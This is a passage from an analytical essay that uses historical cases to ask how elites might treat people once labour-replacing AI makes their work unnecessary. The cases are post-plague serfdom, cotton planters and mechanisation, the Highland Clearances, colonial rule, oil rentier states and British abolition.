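| Before the population falls | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After, near thriving towns | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| After, with strong export demand and few towns | 14 | 7 | 7 |

The lord in the second row has less to gain from force than before, and the lord in the third row has more. With labour-replacing AI, the first column would fall towards zero and employers would have no reason to force people to work. The second column would probably fall as well, because machines would do the work in the towns too. Workers would no longer be coerced, but they would have very poor alternatives.

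### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347–1351 is the natural test case for scarce labour. Broadstreet's *How the Black Death Changed European History* gives death toll estimates of 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population. English landowners reacted as Domar would expect. In 1349 the crown ordered able-bodied people under sixty who had no land or trade of their own to accept work at pre-plague wages, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 added detailed limits and penalties.

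Wages rose after the Black Death. Food prices rose too for a generation, but by the middle of the fifteenth century an English labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague, and serfdom was dying out. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises the usual explanation that the plague left farms empty, so a peasant with a harsh lord could leave and take one.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here. He suggested that landowners were divided because the plague had killed a larger share of peasants on some estates than on others, and the landowners who had lost the most wanted peasants on other estates to be free to move to theirs. He also wondered whether a switch to sheep, which need few shepherds, had made workers less necessary. But the figures he found did not support this, since legal exports of English wool, raw and in cloth, fell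 from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

East of the Elbe, population losses were followed by more serfdom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe's demand for eastern grain kept labour valuable in the east, while peasants had few places to go because towns were weak and scattered. This explanation, which matches the third row of the table, is plausible, but they don't test it. The timing also fits only loosely, since eastern lords mostly tightened serfdom more than a century after the plague.

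The weakness of eastern towns may itself have resulted from the plague and politics. *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* compares otherwise similar cities along historic borders. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the East fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the West, and local self-government advanced only in the West. So a peasant's alternatives depended partly on whether townspeople had won power.

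In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Gingerich and Vogler argue that in the German lands where the plague killed enough people to make labour expensive, serfdom became unworkable, and villages and towns developed early forms of elected government whose habits survived into modern politics. They find that the areas the plague hit hardest gave Hitler's party significantly lower shares of the vote in 1930 and July 1932. It is hard to trace an effect across nearly six centuries, and the plague travelled with trade, so the worst-hit places may already have been more commercial. If the finding holds, though, the rights people won when labour was scarce lasted after it became plentiful again.

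By 1600 England's population had recovered and wages had lost most of their gains, yet serfdom did not return. This is probably not a second example, because on Domar's theory landowners had no reason to bring serfdom back once labour was cheap again.

### Prison for leaving work

The English labour laws long outlasted the emergency that produced them. *How Green Was My Valley?* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2009) reports that a worker's breach of contract was a crime from 1351 to 1875. Magistrates could fine or imprison a miner who walked out before his contract ended.

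Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, tested whether employers prosecuted workers more often when they needed more labour. Because disputes may affect output, they used changes in textile, iron and coal prices that local employers and workers had not caused, rather than comparing busy and quiet years. When prices rose and employers wanted more workers, prosecutions increased. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had seen more prosecutions.

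This is the cleanest evidence for the labour demand effect, because the law and the government were the same everywhere and only demand varied. But the workers got something in return. An earlier version of the paper, *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, explains that employers could offer lower but steadier pay because workers could not easily leave in good years. Employers prosecuted more when industry boomed, and workers needed political power to stop them. Parliament repealed the law eight years after the 1867 reform gave many urban workingmen the vote.

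### The cotton planters

After the American Civil War, southern cotton planters could no longer own their workers but needed them as much as ever. Many of those workers became tenants or sharecroppers, families who farmed a plot for a share of the crop. *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (Alston and Ferrie, 1999) is the fullest study of how planters treated them and what changed when machines arrived.

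A planter might give a loyal tenant housing, a garden plot, fuel, credit, medical care, help in old age and enough to get through a bad season, and might speak to the sheriff on the tenant's behalf. Alston and Ferrie call this exchange of goods for dependable labour *paternalism*, and say they mean no judgement by the word. The most important benefit was protection from physical violence, which Black tenants needed because they had few civil rights that anyone would enforce. Through the politicians who acted for them, planters helped maintain the discriminatory climate that made this protection valuable.

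They went to this trouble because cotton needed many workers for much of the year, spread over too large an area to watch them all. If a tenant left before the harvest, the planter could lose a good part of it. Families tended to stay, and to work without much supervision, when leaving meant losing their house, their credit and their help in old age. A federal pension threatened this arrangement because the planter could not take it away.

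*Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) traces the consequences in Congress. Southern Democrats faced little opposition at home, so they stayed for decades and rose by seniority to chair the important committees. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from both old-age and unemployment insurance. Officials said it would be hard to collect contributions from them, but Britain solved the same problem in 1936 by recording farm workers' contributions with stamps in a book. Alston and Ferrie suspect that officials kept the staff reports behind the American bill confidential for decades because the reports differed so much from the final act.

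The details of the act fit their explanation. Old-age insurance would have paid workers according to their contributions, so planters had to keep farm workers out of it. They did not need a national exclusion from old-age pensions, a separate programme of relief for the poor, because each state could keep its own payments low. Mothers' aid was already lower in the South, averaging $19.68 per recipient in 1934 against $25.82 in other states. Later, Louisiana and Georgia refused aid to families whose children were seven or older if the mother could be working in the fields.

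Southern politicians welcomed federal money from the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, which paid farmers to plant less and left local landowners in charge. But they fought the Farm Security Administration, which lent to poor tenants and tried to get them better contracts, and in 1943 they drastically cut its most threatening programmes.

The mechanical cotton picker then let planters manage with far fewer workers. Alston and Ferrie report that one Arkansas plantation, Wilson, mechanised almost entirely within a year in the early 1960s and went from 10,000 workers to 100. The figures come from a conversation with its owners. Planters who no longer needed loyal workers also no longer needed to keep federal welfare out. Alston and Ferrie argue that this is why Southern congressmen stopped blocking it, which allowed Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes to pass.

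### How good is the evidence?

The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, raises a problem with the dates. Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in stages in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before the mechanical picker was in wide use. If planters still needed tied workers, it is unclear why their congressmen gave way.

Planters may have acted on the expectation that they would soon need fewer workers. In the Los Angeles Times' *They Wished We’d Go Back to Africa, but Chicago was Close Enough*, the journalist Nicholas Lemann writes that planters in the Mississippi Delta were absolutely opposed to black workers leaving for the North before the Second World War. In the early 1940s the King & Anderson plantation sent two managers to Chicago to persuade former sharecroppers to return. When word spread of a 1944 demonstration of the mechanical cotton picker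 on the nearby Hopson plantation, white attitudes to migration changed "almost instantly", although machines still picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950. If planters could welcome their workers' departure years before they could do without them, they could also have stopped caring about Social Security early. This explanation makes the theory fit the evidence, but it also makes the theory harder to prove wrong, because people could be acting either on need or on the expectation that need will end.

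Kousser has other objections. Nobody knows how many planters offered these benefits, how many workers got them or how generous they were. If they were rare or meagre, planters may simply have opposed welfare because it would have raised wages. Growers in California, who employed migrants and offered them no such protection, fought federal interference just as hard. Racism was surely part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since excluding farm workers affected more white workers than black ones. Southern politics was also changing for reasons unconnected with cotton. Cities and suburbs were growing, and nearly 40 percent of black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

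These objections weaken the claim that the picker made the American welfare state possible more than they weaken the narrower claim that planters treated workers according to their usefulness. Lemann's evidence for the narrower claim is about what planters wanted, so it doesn't depend on what Congress did.

### What became of the workers

The protection mostly disappeared with the jobs. In *How White Flight Ravaged the Mississippi Delta*, one Delta resident says that landowners laid people off and "pushed the shanties down", leaving them with nowhere to go. *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore* argues that officials designed southern welfare and development policies to encourage black people to leave, which spared rich white families responsibility for workers they no longer needed. By the mid-1960s hundreds of thousands had left.

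By then, the planters' families also had a political motive. Black people were a majority in many plantation counties and were beginning to vote. In 1962, as a registration drive got under way in Leflore County, Mississippi, local officials stopped handing out federal surplus food to some 22,000 people, most of them black. Because the planters' families saw a political threat in the people whose labour they no longer needed, it is hard to say how they would have treated people who were useless to them but posed no threat.

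The planters may never have cared about their workers, since the change was fast and a change of heart would have taken years. Alston and Ferrie suspect that some planters and workers did become close, but their explanation doesn't require affection on either side. Better evidence is that white people withheld help that would have taken almost no money or effort. After the King & Anderson managers came home from Chicago empty-handed, white leaders in the nearby town of Clarksdale asked black leaders for a list of grievances, then did nothing about any of them. The list included lynchings, cheating over sharecroppers' accounts, the lack of hospitals, and the refusal of white people to call black adults "Mister" and "Missus".

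Using courtesy titles would have cost the planters nothing, yet they withheld them even when they badly wanted workers to come back, so it seems too kind to say they were merely exposed as indifferent. Alston and Ferrie note that planters valued deference for its own sake. In the earlier algebra, some of them may have put a *negative* weight on their workers' standing and given up a little profit to keep it low. Jerome (2020), in *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, found that the Delta's agricultural reformers still wanted to preserve racial segregation after the economy it rested on had gone. Some bad values are therefore likely to outlast the incentives that encouraged them, just as people hope good values will.

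None of this shows what individual planters felt. Some may have kept on old tenants who could no longer pick. Nobody knows how common such help was while planters needed workers, and even less is known about it after they stopped needing them.

Many of the workers escaped complete destitution because the planters were not the only powerful people in the country. Congress made food stamps permanent in 1964 and created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, and northern cities had jobs, though fewer as time went on. If Alston and Ferrie are right, it helped that the planters no longer needed the workers, because once they gained nothing from the workers' dependence, they had less reason to stop others from relieving it. Workers who lost their usefulness to every employer and government at once could not count on such help.

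### The machine or the departure?

Workers often left before the machines arrived. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compares counties flooded in the great Mississippi flood of 1927 with similar counties nearby that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties immediately, and their numbers did not recover. Over the following years, landowners there modernised and used more capital than landowners in the dry counties. Cheap labour had discouraged them from buying machinery earlier.

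Hornbeck and Naidu also find that landowners resisted the departures. In Greenville, Mississippi, the relief committee planned to evacuate thousands of black refugees from the levee by steamboat. Planters, who needed their labour, objected that the workers would never come back. The committee reversed itself, and the refugees stayed in camps on the levee.

Fligstein argues in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* that the decisive change came in the 1930s, long before the mechanical cotton picker. Large farmers took federal payments for planting less cotton, bought tractors and got rid of tenants. Holley describes in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* how many also cheated tenants out of their share of the payments.

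Yet in these same years, southern congressmen were fighting to keep farm workers out of Social Security. The two were compatible because tractors could plough but only people could pick, so planters needed fewer families year-round but still needed many workers at harvest. Pizzolato (2024) shows in *Constructing debt* that southern planters used debt to try to hold workers in place for as long as the fields required them. A worker who was needed for only a few months a year could suffer both from being needed and from not being needed. Partial automation by AI might leave many people in that position.

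### Sheep and kelp

Until the Jacobite defeat at Culloden in 1746, clan chiefs in the Scottish Highlands valued their tenants partly as fighting men. Parliament then abolished the chiefs' private courts and military rights. Over the next hundred years, landlords moved or evicted tens of thousands of people in the Highland Clearances, largely to make room for sheep, which brought in higher rents.

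At first many landlords wanted to keep the people they moved, and resettled them on the coast, where families burned kelp, a seaweed, to make alkali for soap and glass. War with France kept out foreign supplies and made kelp very profitable. Landlords who depended on it backed the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which made emigration more expensive in the name of passengers' safety. After the war the price of kelp collapsed. Like the Delta planters, the landlords stopped opposing their workers' departure when the work ran out. They began to encourage emigration and even to pay for it.

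When blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, landlords who had equally little use for their tenants treated them very differently. Norman MacLeod, a hereditary chief on Skye, spent so much on feeding people that he ruined himself and had to take a clerk's job in London. John Gordon of Cluny, who had bought South Uist and Barra only a few years before, shipped well over two thousand islanders to Canada, some of them by force, according to witnesses. MacLeod's family had not needed tenants to fight for them for a century, so his sacrifice is hard to explain unless he cared about his tenants or felt a strong obligation to help them.

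Many old families went bankrupt and sold to outsiders like Gordon, so some of the harsher treatment came from new owners. Many landlords' heavy debts also contributed, as did population growth, which had left people heavily dependent on potatoes. A new poor law in 1845 made landowners fear that they would have to pay for tenants who could not support themselves. In the landlords' accounts, those tenants were an expense, and they lived on land that sheep could use.

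### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted workers

Colonial history gives the clearest examples of how dangerous it is to live on land that a powerful actor wants. Spanish officials in the Andes lived off the people they had conquered, and forced villages to send men to the silver mines at Potosí. The villagers suffered terribly, but their rulers had a reason to want the villages to continue. British settlers in Australia wanted pasture, and the people already living on it were mostly an obstacle to them. In Tasmania, settlers and soldiers fought and killed Aboriginal people through the 1820s, and in the 1830s the government removed about two hundred survivors to a small island, where most of them died.

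The need for labour gave workers weak protection where they were easy to replace. Caribbean sugar planters, who needed labour but did not need any particular labourer to live, worked enslaved people to death and bought others from Africa.

When the Herero people rose against German rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1904, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying them, partly because the colony needed them as herders and workers. Berlin sent General Lothar von Trotha to take command. He drove the Herero into the desert and ordered his men to shoot those who came back. By many estimates more than half of the Herero died. Leutwein was right about the colony's interests, but his argument did not save them. The colony then ran short of labour, and the authorities put the survivors to forced work.

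Differences in the need for labour do not fully explain the contrast between kinds of colony. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite evidence that Europeans set up more coercive institutions where the population was dense, which runs against Domar's argument. They suggest that coercion is more profitable when there are more people to coerce. Dense populations were also harder to displace. Disease killed a large share of the people in many settler colonies before or alongside the violence, and in much of the tropics it killed too many Europeans for them to settle in large numbers. Whether colonists wanted land or workers therefore depended partly on how many local people were still alive when they arrived.

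## Rulers who live on oil instead of taxes

A large oil field can fund a government while employing only a few thousand people, many of them foreigners. Economists call such income *rent*, meaning income that comes from owning something scarce and requires little work from the population. A *rentier state* gets its income mainly from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to resemble income from oil, and oil states are the closest thing to a real-world test of what happens when a ruler doesn't need taxpayers.

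Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) cites an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Within about a decade, many rulers had more money than ever and hardly needed to tax farmers or traders.

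### Neglect or generosity?

Two bodies of theory predict opposite behaviour from such rulers. Formal models of kleptocracy, meaning rule by people who use the state to enrich themselves, predict that they will neglect schools and clinics. These services help the economy grow, which raises tax revenue, but a ruler with oil has little use for taxes. Educated and healthy people are also better able to organise against him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who helped develop selectorate theory, are among those who make this second argument.

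Rentier state theory, which grew largely out of research on the Middle East, predicts that rulers with plenty of oil money will be generous, because they can buy political quiet with jobs, free services and low taxes. Political scientists call this *co-optation*.

Both theories can hold even if the ruler cares about no one, but they differ on what he gains from helping people once their work no longer matters to him. In the kleptocracy models he gains almost nothing, and he may lose if schools produce opponents. In rentier state theory he can still spend money to keep people quiet. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that rentier state theory never explained in any detail why a ruler who could keep the money would choose to share it. They argue that oil rulers share when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government, and otherwise mostly don't.

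### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each seem to support a different theory. Both received slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89. The gap should be wider if the same measure is used for both countries, because child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five and infant mortality only those before the age of one.

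Equatorial Guinea had less time to improve. One of Africa's most murderous dictators ruled it for most of the 1970s, and it began producing oil on a large scale only in the mid-1990s. But in 2010, after more than a decade of wealth, most of its people were still extremely poor, while a small group around the president controlled the oil money.

Oman fitted first one theory and then the other. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered there in the 1960s, was determined to stay out of debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that schooling led to revolt: "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

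In 1965 a rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while oil money came in and its neighbours grew richer. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and in 1969 a second movement began to organise young people elsewhere in Oman. British officials doubted that the sultan could survive beyond 1971. In July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

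Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 but was still only 92% of revenue. Oil paid for both schools and soldiers, so Qaboos did not have to choose between them. In 1975 he spent 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security, and by 1976 the rebels had lost.

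### What the new sultan wanted

Eibl and Hertog found several clues about Qaboos's motives in British archives. In 1966 he complained privately that his father had lost touch with ordinary Omanis and ignored what they asked for. When he took power, he said he was angry that his father had failed to use the country's new wealth to meet its people's needs. A British official who talked with him in 1971 recorded that he "fully realized the importance to the stability of the Sultanate" of developing the country quickly.

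Said and his son Qaboos had the same oil and faced the same revolt, so the threat alone did not determine how Oman treated its people. Their disagreement was partly about what worked. Even two entirely selfish rulers could disagree about whether schools would cause a revolution, as Said thought, or prevent one, as Qaboos did.

Eibl and Hertog argue that diplomats had no reason to flatter Qaboos in confidential reports, and had complained freely about his father. That is good reason to believe he wanted development, but weaker evidence of why he wanted it. British officials cared about stability, so a sultan who wanted their help would naturally talk to them about stability, and they would write down what he said.

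Qaboos's conduct after the war is more informative. Left-wing movements had almost disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, yet the government went on providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare is hard to take back because cutting it gives people something to unite against. On this view, the ruler still acts out of fear, but of a revolt that his own cuts would provoke. Qaboos probably still had that fear in 2011, when he responded to street protests by promising 50,000 new government jobs. Fear helps explain why he didn't close clinics, but it is a weaker explanation for why Omani children came to survive at a far higher rate than children in most of the region. It seems likely that he also cared about his people, or at least took pride in the country he was building, though the archives don't show how much.

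### Movements that want the capital

Other Gulf monarchies had experiences similar to Oman's, although Oman could have been a special case because British advisers were powerful there and the coup was also a family quarrel. In Abu Dhabi in 1966, Sheikh Zayed replaced a brother who had been reluctant to spend the oil money, and began developing the country at once. The ruler of Dubai told British officials in 1967, quoting King Faisal of Saudi Arabia, that revolution comes from poverty.

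To find out whether the pattern holds outside the Gulf, Eibl and Hertog studied *subversion*, by which they mean organised movements with mass support that want to overthrow the political system or change it fundamentally. These movements need not be violent, but they must last. Riots and plots within the ruling family don't count. Eibl and Hertog distinguish movements that want to take over the central government from separatist ones. A ruler may hope to win over supporters of the first kind by providing hospitals, but separatists are harder to win over, and rulers usually send troops against them.

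The data on these movements came from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political systems. A movement counted if it posed a substantial threat to the regime, and a country counted as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

Eibl and Hertog used a *synthetic control*, an estimate of what would have happened to a country without the threat. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because school enrolment was rising almost everywhere. They first identified trends shared by unthreatened countries. They then used at least ten years of data from before the threat to measure how closely the threatened country had followed each trend, and projected its enrolment forward. If the projection is 35% and actual enrolment was 50%, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

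The table gives the estimated effects on enrolment over the 15 years after a movement appeared, in percentage points, with the number of threatened countries in brackets.

| Kind of movement | Schooling | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks central power | Secondary | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 (13) |
| Seeks central power | Primary | +9.7 (7) | −5.9 (8) |
| Separatist | Secondary | +0.4 (4) | −5.5 (6) |
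| Separatist | Primary | −8.9 (3) | +11.5 (4) |

The results for secondary schools match the theory well. Enrolment rose only where the government had oil money and its opponents wanted to control the capital. Access to health care and to good basic education also became more equal in those countries.

The primary school results are much less reliable. They suggest that separatist movements in oil-poor countries raised enrolment by 11.5 points, the opposite of what Eibl and Hertog expected and of what happened in secondary schools. The estimate comes from four countries, and even poor countries have often got nearly every child into primary school, which leaves little room for a threat to raise enrolment. A second method, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with the amount of oil, found no clear pattern for primary schools but a positive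 effect on secondary enrolment in countries with a lot of oil. For a country with rents as high as Oman's, it estimates an effect of about 8 points, so the true effect on secondary enrolment may be well below 15.

Nine countries is also a small sample, and the effect seems to come from left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Repression increased in all four groups of countries, so people did not simply gain from the threat. Threats don't arise at random, and poor services may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog reply that services in such countries would already have been getting worse, which should make any later improvement harder to detect.

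They didn't test whether oil rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil do, so the prediction of neglect rests on other studies and on cases like Equatorial Guinea. But the findings do suggest that rulers helped their people only when they both had money and feared revolt. The tsar's government, which had much less money to spare, faced restless peasants but gave them neither seats nor schools. Labour-replacing AI could give a ruler far more money than oil does, but if it also made revolt hopeless, he would lose the reason many of these rulers had for spending money on their people.

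### Does oil make people worse off?

Most cross-country studies find that oil is bad for health and education. Eibl and Hertog object that most of them compare oil states with other countries that have the same GDP per person. Oil itself raises GDP, sometimes enormously, so this is the wrong comparison.

Suppose a country without oil would have had an income of $3,000 per person and 45% of its teenagers in school. With oil, its income is $15,000 per person and 60% are in school. A manufacturing country with the same income has 90% in school. A researcher who holds income constant will conclude that oil lowered enrolment by 30 percentage points, although it raised enrolment by 15.

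Studies that avoid this mistake give a more favourable picture. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) followed countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. The discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant mortality, but they weakened democratic institutions. People in an oil state can thus be better off than they would be without oil and still receive far less than their government could afford to give them. The manufacturing country still gives a reasonable idea of what $15,000 per person can buy, though it is a poor guide to the effects of oil.

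How long rulers expect to stay in power also seems to matter, as it does in Olson's theory. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) finds that in non-democracies, oil is particularly likely to harm children's survival where leaders don't expect to stay long. Such leaders tend to spend the oil money on patronage for their supporters and neglect public services.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

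If oil also protects rulers from elections, people lose their bargaining power as well as their usefulness to rulers. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the common view that oil protects rulers in this way. They argued that oil states might be undemocratic for reasons that predate oil, so comparing them with other countries proves little. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian. Many of their tests suggested that it made them more democratic.

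Andersen and Ross used the same data and found that this was right only up to the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was about fivefold if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil producers. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after 1980, which is partly why Haber and Menaldo saw no harm. But other countries changed much more, and Andersen and Ross argue that nobody can judge the effect of oil without comparing the two groups.

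The size of the effect is uncertain. If the change is dated to 1980, a large rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's score on a 0-to-100 democracy scale by one point over five years. If the change is dated to 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. Both figures are averages that include democracies, where oil may have no effect, so they probably understate the effect in dictatorships.

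The objection about GDP applies here too. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in an early draft of their paper, report that the political scientist Michael Herb found oil's net harm to democracy to be negligible once he estimated how rich oil states would have been without it. Herb's 2005 result doesn't explain why the gap opened when it did. The timing fits Andersen and Ross's explanation that oil began to protect dictators once governments, rather than foreign companies, received the rents. They say they can't prove this because good data on nationalisation don't exist. If they are right, whether a ruler controlled AI income would matter more for a country's politics than how much the country depended on it.

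### Countries that were already democracies

Several studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive but does not, on average, harm existing democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested for this difference in twelve developing countries, using a synthetic control for each. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of them, but it did not change significantly in India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand.

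This is weaker support than it seems. The study looked at what happened after oil discoveries peaked, when a country finds less and less new oil, and not at what happened when oil money arrived. The hypothesis was that rulers who see the resource running down will try harder to keep others away from what is left. Neither India nor Colombia has ever relied mainly on oil. In the years before the peak, rents from all natural resources came to about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia, compared with 40% in the Republic of Congo. The result shows that two democracies survived a modest change in their oil prospects.

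Norway is a better example, though Masi and Ricciuti left it out because they studied only developing countries. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as successes that any theory of the resource curse has to explain. When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, it had been a democracy for generations and already had national insurance for everyone. It taxed oil profits at very high rates and from the 1990s put the proceeds into a public fund, which is now worth well over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Governments of both left and right have mostly kept to a rule that limits how much of the fund they can spend each year.

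Norway shows that voters can keep control of a huge oil income that hardly depends on their work. But the Norwegian state never stopped needing its people. About three quarters of working-age Norwegians have jobs, they pay high taxes, and the country's oil fund covers only about a fifth of government spending. Norway also drafts young men and women into its army. So it's good evidence that a strong democracy can survive great wealth, but much weaker evidence about whether one can survive when the state no longer needs its citizens, which no country has yet tested.

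### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In the richest Gulf states, citizens live best even though the economy needs their work least. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar is a citizen. Citizens get free schooling and health care, help with housing and usually a well-paid government job if they want one. Migrants build the towers, drive the taxis and look after the children. The country would come to a halt if all the migrants stopped work for a month, while the same stoppage by citizens would mainly disrupt government offices.

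Yet migrants have far fewer rights. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Until 2020 most migrants in Qatar could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatar then introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, or about $275. Many migrants come because they still earn much more than they could at home, so employers can easily replace them, just as Caribbean planters could replace the people they worked to death. The state needs migrants' labour but not any particular migrant, and it can deport those who strike.

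*Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* (Cammett, Diwan and Leber, 2019) proposes that rulers share oil money with groups in proportion to the trouble each group could cause. This helps explain the citizens' position, since they are hard to deport and their families have connections in the army and at court. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion of new spending, much of it on housing, wages and benefits for citizens.

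Cammett and colleagues add that oil income per person matters. In 2014 oil and gas rents came to more than $30,000 per person in Qatar, but far less in populous countries such as Algeria and Iraq. A Qatari who already receives a great deal has little to gain from a risky rebellion. Rulers in the populous countries can't make everyone rich, so they also try to hold back private businesses that might finance a revolt. Gulf rulers first had to persuade important groups that they would share the money, so oil alone did not create the Gulf bargain.

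Gulf rulers may treat their citizens well out of concern for them as well as fear. They share a language, a religion and often tribal ties with their citizens, and may care more about them than about a bricklayer from Nepal. The two motives are hard to separate because the people closest to the ruler are also the most able to threaten him. Either way, someone's usefulness as a worker is a poor guide to how well the Gulf states treat them.

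Gulf citizens have lived comfortably for decades without their work being essential, which is encouraging for people who expect AI to take their jobs. But that comfort depends on citizenship, and rulers decide who gets to be a citizen. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. If AI replaced migrant workers, Gulf states could send them home. Most people replaced in their own country would have nowhere else to go, and their treatment would depend on whether the powerful saw them as fellow citizens or as surplus workers.

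### Where AI would differ from oil

Rulers can use oil money to pay soldiers, but they still need people to serve. Qaboos needed Omani troops, British officers and, from late 1972, Iranian forces. A few rulers have hired foreign guards, as the president of Equatorial Guinea did with Moroccans, but most still rely on many of their own people to obey orders. The shah of Iran had oil and one of the strongest armies in the region. In 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and early the next year his generals declared the army neutral and his government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and automated soldiers would have been much harder to remove.

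Oil states also depend on foreigners. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* quotes Hussein Mahdavy's original 1970 definition, in which a rentier state lives on payments from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Foreign buyers can impose sanctions, and a foreign protector can help remove a ruler, as Britain did in Oman. Outsiders would have less influence of this kind over a country whose AI produced most of what its rulers wanted, though the country might still depend on them for computer chips.

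Oil runs out, and its price can collapse. When the price fell in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped paying state employees a cost-of-living allowance. Rulers who expect the oil to run out also have a reason to educate their people, who may have to support the state again one day. Income from AI need not run out, so it could pay for generous benefits indefinitely. But a ruler who never expected to need workers again would have no reason to prepare people for work.

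Finally, oil states exist in a world where most governments still need their people. Their rulers could hire teachers and doctors trained by other countries, and their citizens could see how people lived elsewhere. Omanis rebelled partly because their neighbours were getting richer and they were not. If most governments stopped needing workers at about the same time, people might have no better-treated neighbours to compare themselves with.

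## Help for those who could give nothing in return

Intrinsic concern is easiest to see when helping brings the helper nothing. Britain spent sixty years trying to end the Atlantic slave trade, even though the enslaved Africans had no votes in Britain and paid it no taxes, and Britain could expect to make less money without slavery.

### What ending the slave trade cost

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the colonies' slaves. Until 1867, British governments also bribed, pressed and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop trading slaves. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that all this cost about 1.8% of national income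 a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly of disease. They consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

Lost income from the slave trade and lower exports to the West Indies make up more than half of the cost. The navy, diplomats and courts took only 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation for slave owners another 0.09%. (The separate items add up to 1.95%, perhaps because two overlap.) So Britain gave up far more by ending a harm it profited from than it spent on stopping other countries' slave trading. Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

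The patrols grew until, around 1850, they took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Over the whole campaign they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders were still shipping more than half a million people across the Atlantic every decade. The trade fell sharply only after 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships and Brazil finally enforced a ban.

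In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain had given up little, because slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and ending it suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business because the public mobilised against it. He used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams. According to The New York Review of Books, they show that trade with the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and that its share of British trade began a long decline only well after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

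Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's claim as discredited. A minority of historians still defend versions of it and point to a glut of sugar just before 1807, but a few bad years for planters would not explain why Britain kept paying for decades. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes, which counts against the suspicion among French and American critics that the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. The new African trade that some abolitionists promised never appeared.

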